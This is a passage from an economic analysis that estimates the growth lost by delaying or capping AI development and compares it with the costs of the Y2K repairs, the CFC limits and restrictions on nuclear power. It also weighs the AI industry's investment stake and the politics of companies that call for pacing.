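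Forecasts of the damage were also far too high. Computerworld reported that Nick Gogerty, an analyst at a London firm, told a U.S. hearing to expect $1.1 trillion of damage worldwide, including about $115 billion in the United States. He expected this damage despite the repairs already under way.

One reply from defenders of the spending is that much of the world ran the same software, so when a large American supplier corrected a program, customers abroad could install the correction without paying for the work. A country's own spending therefore understates the repairs it received. This argument is strong for standard office software but weaker for programs that a bank or ministry had written for itself.

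Some countries that seemed to be doing little about Y2K had just started late. Brown and Campbell noted that Germany and Japan had started slowly but seemed to be catching up by November 1999. Late starters could use testing tools and experience that earlier ones had paid for. This helps explain why the late starters had few failures, but it also suggests that some early starters could have waited and spent less.

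Countries that spent little often had less to repair. China was badly prepared by American standards, but most of its economy made little use of computers. Its lack of serious failures does not show that American banks could have skipped the repairs. Reports of failures are also incomplete, because companies had no reason to publicise faults they had quietly fixed.

Another reply is that the repairs really cost less than $100 billion, because many owners replaced old equipment that they would soon have had to replace anyway. A company that buys a new $1,000 computer every five years and replaces one a year early because of Y2K loses a year's use of the old machine, worth roughly $200. It would have spent the other $800 in any case. Brown and Campbell accepted that some of the $100 billion was spending of this kind, but did not say how much. A lower cost would not show that the repairs prevented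 any damage.

Quiggin's comparison is good evidence that some of the work was unnecessary, but it can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because even the countries that spent little used software that others had corrected. William Daley, the US commerce secretary, defended the spending by saying that "the potential cost of not doing anything was far greater," according to Government Executive's *Y2K costs government, businesses $100 billion* (1999). He was probably right, but owners could also have repaired their critical systems in advance and fixed the rest when they failed. About 10 percent of businesses in one survey were doing this with equipment that contained chips, and more could probably have done the same, though waiting for a failure would have been reckless for a telephone network or a bank's payment system.

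### Why companies paid without a fight

The Y2K repairs were the most expensive of the three remedies, according to official estimates. They cost the United States more in seven years than the EPA expected the original CFC limits to cost over almost ninety years. Only Lieberman's highest estimate for the full CFC phase-out is larger as a share of GDP.

Companies nevertheless paid for Y2K repairs with little resistance, because each was protecting its own systems. A bank that didn't make the repairs could lose customers to a competitor. Brown and Campbell compared the spending to insurance and expected companies to buy different amounts depending on their finances and attitude to risk. A company that spent nothing and was lucky could gain an advantage over its rivals, but few large companies wanted to risk their most important systems.

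Owners had less incentive to make repairs where a failure would mostly hurt other people. A power company with no competitors might keep its customers even after a blackout, so regulators and Congress watched such companies closely. The government also insisted that owners were responsible for their own repairs, so they wouldn't wait for a rescue. The main arguments were about who should pay. China, for example, at first claimed that foreign suppliers had to find and correct the faults in equipment they had sold there.

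The Y2K repairs also didn't eliminate any large industry's product. IBM's sales of complex systems slowed in late 1999 because customers didn't want to disturb computers they had just tested. But those customers still needed computers, and Brown and Campbell expected spending on new technology to pick up in 2000.

By contrast, a company that switched from CFCs to substitutes on its own would have paid the full extra cost and received almost none of the benefit, since everyone shares the ozone layer. Similarly, if only one AI company stopped training stronger models, it would lose sales to its rivals, and if that helped prevent a catastrophe, most of the benefit would go to other people.

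## How much economic growth would restraining AI give up?

Restraining AI would use little labour or equipment, unlike replacing CFCs or repairing the Y2K fault. Almost all of its cost would be forgone benefit, mainly the growth that better AI would have produced. Forecasts of that growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A year's delay would cost about as much as a past remedy if the lowest forecast is right, and several years' worth of output if the highest is.

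### One formula, two answers

Two of the best-known forecasts use the same formula but differ tenfold. The formula adds up cost savings across all tasks to get the rise in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technical progress. For example, if a task makes up 1 percent of the economy's costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.1 percent less.

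MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to a 2024 estimate by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by about 0.66 percent over ten years. He assumed that, of every $100 of output, $20 comes from tasks that AI could affect, and that using AI would become profitable for 23 percent of those tasks, or $4.60, over the ten years. Labour accounts for $2.46 of that, and AI would save 27 percent of the labour cost, or 66 cents per $100 of output.

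In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel assumed that AI could affect $60 of every $100 and would be profitable for half of that, or $30. Labour accounts for $17.10 of the $30, and AI would save 40 percent of that labour cost, or $6.84. Each input is at most about three times Acemoglu's, but their product is ten times as large as his.

Acemoglu's forecast now looks low. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2026 people were using AI for tasks that made up 14 percent of all work, measured by pay, and used it about one in ten times they did those tasks. AI therefore had a part in about 1.4 percent of work, compared with the roughly 4.6 percent that Acemoglu's inputs imply after ten years. The definitions differ somewhat, but AI use seems to have reached almost a third of that level in about two years.

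Forecasters also report different measures of growth. In one of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, productivity is 3.1 percent higher by 2030 than it would have been without AI, or about half a percentage point a year since 2024. GDP is 8.3 percent higher, because firms also build more data centres and other capital. Most of the gain comes late, so GDP grows by 5.4 percent in the final year, compared with 2 percent without AI. Reports of this scenario could therefore put the extra growth at half a percentage point a year or at more than three percentage points.

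### Why better AI may not mean much faster growth

The formula works well for small savings but poorly for very large ones. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the parts of production that hold back the rest "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

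Suppose a project takes ten hours and AI can do three of them. Even if AI does those three instantly and for free, seven hours remain, so a worker can finish only 43 percent more projects. A more capable AI doesn't raise output further until it can take over more of the remaining work. When AI can do five of the hours, output doubles, and when it can do nine, output rises tenfold. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few hours, so Jones expects growth to accelerate only once AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit output.

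This argument has some historical support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, found that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. When a task is automated, machines that keep improving take it over, but the tasks people still do limit how much total output rises. Their model predicts that output will be only 4 percent higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100.

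Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers. Jones gives the example of an AI with superhuman programming skill. It may add little to total output while other work holds the economy back, but it could help a criminal hack the financial system. If Jones is right, restraining AI in the early years would give up relatively little growth at a time when the risk was already high.

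Optimists expect AI to take over many tasks within a few years. In the example, a 43 percent gain would add about 9 percentage points a year to growth if it arrived over four years, but less than 2 over twenty. Automation can also remove a limit on investment. Extra machines normally add less and less output because there are too few people to work with them. If the machines can do the work themselves, the extra output can be used to build more machines, which produce still more output. In a model built by Epoch AI, a research group, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of useful tasks.

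*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a median forecast of 2.5 percent annual GDP growth from a survey of economists and AI experts. When respondents were asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the forecast for 2050 rose only to 3.5 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). The experts surveyed disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster AI progress alone may not settle the argument.

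### From 4 percent to 15 percent

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call growth of 4 to 5 percent a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, though they say it isn't a forecast. They believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in that period. They have bet money that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent in any year up to 2033.

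They suggest asking how rich people will be in fifteen years before choosing a growth rate. For the economy to double in that time, it must grow by 4.7 percent a year. To become ten times as large, it must grow by 16.6 percent a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after thirty years.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five things to happen together:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
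- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, rather than on personal services, land and other things it can't supply.
- Firms invest enough to make the extra output, and customers have the money to buy it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

These conditions are linked, since an AI that could automate research would probably automate much other work too. A short burst of growth may not require the last condition. In the most extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the year to January 2030, even though faster research contributes very little.

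Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise economic growth to something like 10 to 15 percent a year. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* presents three scenarios, with results in 2025 dollars. Anthropic sells AI models and so benefits when people expect a lot from them, but only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and the paper gives no probabilities for any of the three.

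| United States at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP in 2025 dollars | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

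The gain in GDP depends heavily on how easily firms can obtain chips, power and buildings. In the extreme scenario, the gain is 21 percent if capital is hard to add and 43 percent if it is unlimited at the current price. Anthropic reports that some outside reviewers saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate how much AI speeds up technical progress.

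### What AI has added so far

The clearest effect on growth so far comes from building data centres rather than using AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. Adding the effect of higher share prices on spending brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Neither figure measures what people gain by using AI. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

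Other evidence is mixed. The St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024, according to Fortune (2026). The bank's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that productivity has since grown much faster in that sector than in the economy as a whole. But Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, conclude that the recent rise in national productivity growth comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that many firms use AI but few use it deeply, and that measured gains are smaller than executives perceive.

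The task formula predicts small effects at this stage. With AI involved in 1.4 percent of work, the inputs Korinek and colleagues use for mid-2026 give a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. All three of their scenarios start from this level of use and diverge almost entirely after 2027, so today's figures can't show whether restraining AI would give up a modest gain or an enormous one.

### The cost of a one-year delay

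Suppose AI would raise annual growth from 2 percent to 5 percent for ten years, before growth returned to 2 percent, and a restraint delays this boom by a year. The economy grows by 2 percent in the first year instead of 5, so output is 2.9 percent lower than it would have been (1.02 divided by 1.05 is 0.971). With or without the restraint, the economy then grows at 5 percent a year through the tenth year, so the gap stays at 2.9 percent. In the eleventh year, growth without the restraint falls to 2 percent while the delayed boom has its last year at 5 percent, and the gap closes.

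American GDP is about $30 trillion, so the loss is $900 billion in the first year, or around $2,600 per person. By the tenth year, the annual loss grows to $1.4 trillion. The present value of all ten years of losses, at a discount rate of 3 percent, is $9.5 trillion, or 32 percent of one year's GDP. As a share of GDP, this is almost thirty times what the United States spent on Y2K repairs.

Under Acemoglu's forecast, the same delay costs very little. Output is about 0.07 percent lower in each of the ten years, or roughly $20 billion a year ($60 per person). The total is about 0.7 percent of one year's GDP before discounting and 0.6 percent after. The EPA's estimate for the CFC limits was 0.5 to 0.9 percent.

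| Forecast, applied for ten years | Output lost in each year | Present value of the loss | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07% | $0.2 trillion | 0.6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7% | $2.0 trillion | 6.5% |
| 5% growth, the top of Moll and Imas's range | 2.9% | $9.5 trillion | 32% |
| 10% growth, the bottom of Amodei's range | 7.3% | $32 trillion | 106% |
| 15% growth, the top of Amodei's range | 11.3% | $65 trillion | 218% |

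The first two rows count only higher productivity. If firms also invested more in response, the losses would be somewhat larger, though Acemoglu's would still be close to the cost of a past remedy. From the second row down, a one-year delay costs more than any of the past remedies did, even using Lieberman's highest estimate for CFCs.

Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy has to accept that delaying it would be expensive. People who expect AI to add little to the economy can call restraint cheap, but then lost growth isn't a strong reason for them to oppose it.

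### Postponed or lost for good

The gap closes in this example because AI raises growth only for a time. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of technology to the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were installing electric lights, then went back to growing at its usual rate, from a higher level. The dynamo and the microscope had longer-lasting effects, the dynamo because it made many other inventions possible and the microscope because it made research more productive.

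If AI permanently raised growth to 5 percent a year, a one-year delay would leave output 2.9 percent lower in every later year. The present value of the loss over the first thirty years would be $35 trillion, or 117 percent of one year's GDP. Over an unlimited period, the total would be infinite, because the annual loss would grow by 5 percent a year and the discount rate is only 3 percent. Economists often use a higher discount rate in such cases, since people in a fast-growing economy will be richer and an extra dollar will matter less to them.

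Korinek and colleagues treat AI's effect on research as closer to the temporary case. In their model, new ideas become harder to find, so a one-off increase in research eventually raises the level of technology but doesn't permanently speed up growth. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. This estimate could be too low. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. But a proof doesn't raise output until someone finds a use for it, and many other discoveries still have to go through lab work, trials and manufacturing.

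A permanent cap on AI's abilities would be far more expensive than a delay. If the whole ten-year boom depended on models above the cap, output would be a quarter lower from the tenth year onwards. The present value of the loss over thirty years would be about $215 trillion, or seven years' GDP, which is more than twenty times the cost of the one-year delay. If governments kept renewing a pause, its cost would rise towards that of a permanent cap.

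### What the sum leaves out

**People would keep adopting existing models during a pause.** The calculation instead treats all of AI's contribution to growth as postponed. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, AI raises productivity by about 3.2 percent by 2030 according to the simple formula. If models had stopped improving in mid-2026 but people had still come to use them for 40 percent of the work the models can do, the gain would be 1.2 percent, more than a third as large. If the same share of the benefit survived the one-year delay, the cost of the delay would fall from $9.5 trillion to about $6 trillion. The share could be larger because people haven't yet tried existing models on everything the models can do, or smaller because some firms will adopt AI only when it becomes more reliable.

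**Some of the extra GDP only replaces worn-out equipment.** In the substantial scenario, the country has 13.8 percent more capital by 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is normally worth about three and a half years' output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year. Replacing the additional equipment would take about 2.4 percent of GDP a year, reducing the gain from 8.3 percent to about 6 percent. AI chips probably lose value faster, which would reduce the gain further. On the other hand, the calculation also excludes the slump that an abrupt halt to data-centre building could cause.

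**GDP misses many benefits.** When someone uses a free chatbot to understand a lease or help a child with homework, GDP may not change. Korinek and colleagues do not assign a value to AI's use at home, and Moll and Imas also warn that GDP may not fully capture how much AI improves people's lives. GDP also measures better health badly. Delay would therefore give up more than GDP estimates show, perhaps much more, but nobody has a reliable figure for the difference.

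**A delay would postpone job losses.** In the extreme scenario, 17.9 percent of workers from office and professional occupations are unemployed by 2030, compared with 2.9 percent normally. The GDP figures already subtract the output these people would have produced, but they don't include the distress of losing a career. A one-year delay would only postpone that distress by a year, unless workers used the time to retrain or governments used it to prepare support. Pacing could help more, because workers would have longer to move into other jobs.

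**The gains would be unequal.** In the substantial scenario, owners of capital receive about nine-tenths of the extra income. In the extreme one, workers' total income is almost the same as without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and fewer people have such jobs. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could restore the income of office and professional workers and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off, but Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has made transfers of that size in response to a new technology. Without such a transfer, many office workers would be better off under a delay, but electricians, builders and care workers would not, because their wages in the extreme scenario are a third higher than without AI.

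## How large is the industry's stake in AI compared with industries curbed before?

The AI companies' incumbent stake is the revenue, investment, share value, debt and jobs that depend on the technology continuing. Although the growth lost by restraining AI is unknown, companies know how much they have already spent on it and how much they owe. Like share prices, the stake is a poor measure of what society would lose, but it affects how hard companies would fight a restraint and how far the damage would spread if they lost.

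### What companies have put into AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, about 2.2 percent of US GDP (around $33 trillion at 2026 prices). Amazon and Google have told investors to expect a large increase in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars that year, unless there is serious pacing of AI development.

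Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of its spending in the quarter. Other totals differ because they cover different companies or types of spending. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) also counts Oracle and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. Furman estimates that spending on American data centres and the equipment inside them, whoever pays for it, is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

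Until recently, the four companies could easily pay for all this from their own cash. Over the past year, the cash they had left after capital spending fell by 70 percent, from $209 billion to $62 billion. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum 2026).

Cloud companies therefore rely more on outside lenders, often through separate firms that own a single project. Meta, for example, kept a minority share in the joint venture that owns its Hyperion data centre, and will rent the site from it. According to *史上最大投资潮*, 许's Chinese account of a podcast with Van Nieuwerburgh, the venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion, and the debt doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet. If the project's income fell by 10 percent, its owners could lose everything they had put in, and if it fell further,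 the lenders would start to lose money too. Such arrangements carry about $1.4 trillion of debt, and banks hold roughly half of it.

Revenue is much smaller than investment but is growing faster. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July 2026. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so at a fast-growing company it is well above the past year's actual revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026, compared with $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the company's filing (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026).

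Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. It raised $81 billion, more than any company had before in an initial public offering, and was worth about $1.75 trillion when trading closed that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That value is more than fifty times its annual revenue, estimated by doubling its revenue for the first half of the year. Investors are paying mainly for growth that hasn't happened yet, and much of that growth probably depends on better models.

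Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, became the first company worth $5 trillion in October 2025. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in building AI infrastructure account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their value more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. By those figures, the seven now make up about a quarter of the market, up from about a seventh.

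### Stakes in earlier industries

The nearest equivalents for earlier technologies are rough. DuPont's 1975 figure of $8 billion a year covers all CFC-related industries, while the company's own CFC sales were about $600 million in 1987. The US government had spent around $1 billion on a supersonic airliner when Congress stopped the programme in 1971. The journalist James Cook, writing in Forbes in 1985, put American utilities' investment in nuclear power at $125 billion. ISAAA, which promotes genetically modified (GM) crops, estimated world sales of GM seed at about $1.6 billion in 1998, when European governments were starting to block new varieties.

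| Industry | What the figure measures | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC makers and users, US, 1975 | Yearly contribution to the economy | Over $8 billion | 0.5% |
| DuPont's CFC business, 1987 | Yearly sales | About $0.6 billion | 0.01% |
| Supersonic airliner, US, 1971 | Public money spent before cancellation | About $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Nuclear power, US, 1985 | Utilities' investment up to that year | $125 billion | 2.9% |
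| GM seed, world, 1998 | Yearly sales | About $1.6 billion | 0.005% of world GDP |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, July 2026 | Annualised revenue | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| Data centres, US, 2026 | Yearly investment | $840 billion | 2.5% |
| Five cloud companies, 2025–2026 | Capital spending over two years | Over $1.2 trillion | 3.6% |

Comparisons between industries should use the same measure for both, whether sales or investment. As a share of GDP, OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about 25 times as much as DuPont's CFC business did. The 0.5 percent for CFCs is larger than the AI companies' 0.3 percent only because it includes firms that used CFCs, such as refrigerator makers. A comparable figure for AI would include every business that depends on it.

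Of the industries curbed before, nuclear power comes closest to AI in investment. Utilities took about two decades to invest 2.9 percent of a year's GDP in reactors, and five cloud companies have invested a larger share in two years. But the cloud companies' total includes warehouses and foreign data centres, and the utilities' total understates what the earlier reactors cost in 1985 dollars, because it adds up sums from years of high inflation without adjusting them. Much of the utilities' investment was also safer, because regulators often let them recover it through customers' electricity bills.

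The supersonic airliner's $1 billion came from taxpayers, so it is a poor measure of what Boeing, the manufacturer, stood to lose. The figure for GM seed overstates the industry's stake in Europe, since farmers in the Americas bought most of that seed and kept buying it.

The gap will widen if construction goes to plan. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American data centres and their power supply will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. By the same measure, railway building took 2.2 percent a year from 1870 to 1890, and the telecoms boom of the 1990s about 1.1 percent. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, and a later version of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper puts the total at nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI Buildout Draws Private Credit as U.S. Investment Estimate Tops $10 Trillion* (2026).

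### Does the economy depend on AI investment?

Supporters of the industry often say that the American economy would stall without AI, citing mainly the share of recent growth that comes from AI investment. Bloomberg Economics has put that share at about half. Analysts cited by Fortune (2026) put it at a third in late 2025, including the extra spending by people whose technology shares had risen. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

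The most quoted calculation came from Furman, a Harvard economist. He took GDP growth in the first half of 2025 and subtracted the part due to investment in data centres and information technology, which left almost nothing, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*.

One problem with this subtraction is imports. Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers and buys $75 million of them from Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, but GDP measures only what a country produces itself, so statisticians subtract the $75 million and GDP rises by $25 million. If the company cancelled the order, GDP would fall by $25 million rather than $100 million.

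Furman's later estimate of the boom's effect on GDP is only 0.3 percent, mainly because of imports. By the third quarter of 2026, investment in data centres exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP, but imported equipment made up about 1 percentage point of that.

The other problem is that the subtraction is right only if everyone who works on data centres would otherwise be unemployed. That could be close to the truth in a deep recession. But in 2026 the United States has roughly full employment and inflation above the central bank's target, so a data centre draws electricians, steel and loans away from other projects. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) tells a reader who feared that slowing AI would sink the economy that the resources now going into AI "would not otherwise sit idle."

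Investment figures support this view. According to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*, data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, but private productive investment as a whole stayed flat as a share of GDP. Furman reports that, after adjusting for construction costs, spending over the past year fell 22 percent on factories and 13 percent each on offices and warehouses. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that business investment outside technology fell for six quarters in a row and concludes that technology spending appears to have displaced it.

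Some of those projects would have stalled anyway, since tariffs and high interest rates also discourage building. Prices are better evidence that the boom is competing for scarce resources. Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres had pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips, and that these increases, together with higher software prices, were large enough to raise overall inflation. Suppliers with plenty of spare capacity would mostly have sold more at the old price.

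### What would a pullback do?

In Furman's model, if the data-centre boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman describes this as nothing like a recession. The consultancy Capital Economics reached a similar view in November 2026, estimating that a pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026). It also expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without restraint, so part of the loss may come anyway.

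Half a percentage point of growth is about $165 billion. In the earlier example, in which AI raises annual growth to 5 percent, delaying AI by a year costs $900 billion in the first year alone. If AI is that useful, losing its benefits would be much worse than losing the construction work.

Stephen Brown, Capital Economics' chief North America economist, thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm. Data centres take years to build, and developers will finish those they have started if customers are waiting. Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company had more demand than it could supply. A pause on training stronger models might leave demand largely intact, because people would still want to use existing models. A ban on building data centres would stop the work at once, and Brown lists such restrictions as a separate risk.

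A fall in share prices is the greater danger. The analysts cited by Fortune estimated that households' holdings of seven large technology companies rose by $3.8 trillion in 2025, and that the resulting spending added about 0.3 percentage points to growth at the end of the year. In the investor's model of a two-year pause, the S&P 500 immediately loses $20 trillion, about five times that gain. If people cut spending after a loss in the same proportion as they raise it after a gain, growth would fall by roughly 1.5 percentage points, most of a normal year's growth.

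This estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast. American households own only part of the index, prices partly recover within a year in the model, and the central bank would probably cut interest rates. But the estimate leaves out defaults. A data-centre venture with 90 percent debt can fail after a modest fall in income, and banks that lose money on such loans may lend less to everyone else. Furman's model mostly treats a bust as a boom in reverse, so it would miss a banking crisis. A pause could therefore cause a recession, more through the financial system than through lost construction.

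Other countries could suffer more than the United States. American companies import so much of their equipment that Capital Economics expects the damage to fall mainly on the economies that supply it, particularly Taiwan and South Korea. Those two might have no say in an American decision to restrain AI.

### How a few losers can block a policy

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often beat large ones in politics. Suppose a restraint would cost four companies $10 billion each and benefit 340 million Americans by $200 each. The benefits would total $68 billion and the costs $40 billion, so society would gain $28 billion. But one company could spend $1 billion defeating the restraint and still be $9 billion better off. A citizen with $200 at stake has little reason to spend a weekend campaigning, and will get the $200 anyway if other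 people campaign successfully.

The industry's political spending is tiny compared with its stake in AI. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, with more than $100 million. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on buildings and equipment in a little over an hour. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, across all subjects. If the industry thought a restraint was likely, it could easily spend many times more.

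The companies would also have more allies than Olson's small groups usually do. Seven companies make up about a quarter of the stock market, so someone with $100,000 of retirement savings in a fund that tracks the whole market has about $25,000 in them. Restraining AI would also hurt banks, builders and towns that expect tax revenue from a data centre. In 1987, few savers would have noticed the loss of DuPont's CFC sales, which made up only about 2 percent of the company's revenue. Workers are the exception, because technology hiring has stayed limited during the boom, according to Capital Economics. The industry therefore can't threaten as many job losses as its investment might suggest.

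### Why the stake grows with each year of building

By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders have invested just over $2 trillion in their entire history, about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026. A restraint that stranded a tenth of their assets would cost them far more now than at the end of 2024.

The industry's stake includes future spending that companies have already committed to by contract. At the end of September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital spending for the year. It had a further $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't yet begun. A company with such contracts may have to pay for chips even if a new rule leaves it with no use for them. Lenders also have a stake. In November, Apollo and Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of notes to pay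 for Nvidia chips and related equipment for Elon Musk's company SpaceX, which also develops AI models.

A large part of the stake also wears out quickly. Google says its servers and network equipment, about two-thirds of its technical investment, generally last six years. If companies stopped buying chips today, the chips they already own would lose most of their value by the early 2030s. A nuclear reactor, by contrast, can run for decades. The stake keeps growing only because companies spend more each year than their existing equipment loses in value. A rule that applied only to new data centres, with several years' notice, would let owners use up much of what they have already bought.

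Governments that restrain an industry early face weaker opposition but have less evidence to act on. Restraining AI would have cost much less in 2020, when the five largest cloud companies spent about $97 billion on capital investment of all kinds. But few politicians had reason to restrain it then, because that year's models could do so little.

### Why are some companies asking for pacing?

AI companies have not united against restraint, though Olson's argument suggests they would. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Anthropic had already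 given $20 million in February to a campaign group that supports AI safeguards, on the opposite side from Leading the Future.

In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," in which companies shape rules to serve themselves instead of the public.

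Large AI companies could gain from some rules. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a company with $30 billion of revenue would spend less than 0.2% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Rules that limit how fast anyone can improve also protect whoever is ahead. DuPont was in a similar position when it endorsed limits on CFCs.

This explanation fits some supporters better than others. Employees of AI companies often hold shares, so a slowdown that lowered the share price would cost them money. They would gain overall only if weaker competition raised the price by more than the slowdown lowered it. Anthropic's valuation is so high relative to its revenue that even a modest delay in growth could be expensive for its owners. Suppliers such as Nvidia have even less to gain from weaker competition, because they earn more when many AI companies compete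 to buy chips.

A company can also want a rule that slows both it and its rivals, because it would lose customers by slowing down alone. This would explain why Alphabet, weeks after Hassabis backed a slowdown, still expects to spend significantly more in 2027. The spending would also make sense if Alphabet doubted that any binding rule was coming, or preferred a weak one.

The support is narrower than it first appears. The employees asked for the means to pace development, not an immediate slowdown, and Amodei opposes a general pause. A company can accept outside tests and short delays and still keep nearly all of its expected revenue, but it might fight a permanent cap on capability as hard as it can, because a cap would remove most of the growth its investors have paid for.

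The details of a rule can help show whether a company supports it out of public concern or self-interest. An incumbent that wants protection from competitors should prefer a fixed cost that every developer has to pay. It has much less reason to support a rule that exempts small companies and becomes stricter as a developer uses more computing power.

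## What did restricting nuclear power cost?

Italy banned nuclear power, Germany closed working reactors early, and the United States regulated nuclear power in ways that made new reactors slower and more expensive to build. The cost of early closure is the easiest to estimate, because the reactors existed and their output is known. The cost of a ban or of regulation depends on how many reactors people would otherwise have built, which is mostly guesswork.

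### Italy's ban

In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, Italians voted in a referendum to withdraw support for nuclear power. By 1990 the country had closed its last reactors and abandoned a partly built plant at Montalto di Castro. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, voters blocked a government plan to return to nuclear power.

Italy's last three reactors had a combined capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as one large modern reactor. They could have supplied around 8 terawatt-hours a year, less than a twentieth of the electricity Italy then used. The greater loss is the plants Italy would have built later, and nobody can estimate their number with any confidence. Imports offset part of the loss, and French reactors partly replaced Italy's own. Italy buys about a sixth of its electricity from abroad, much of it from France, where reactors produce about two-thirds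 of the power.

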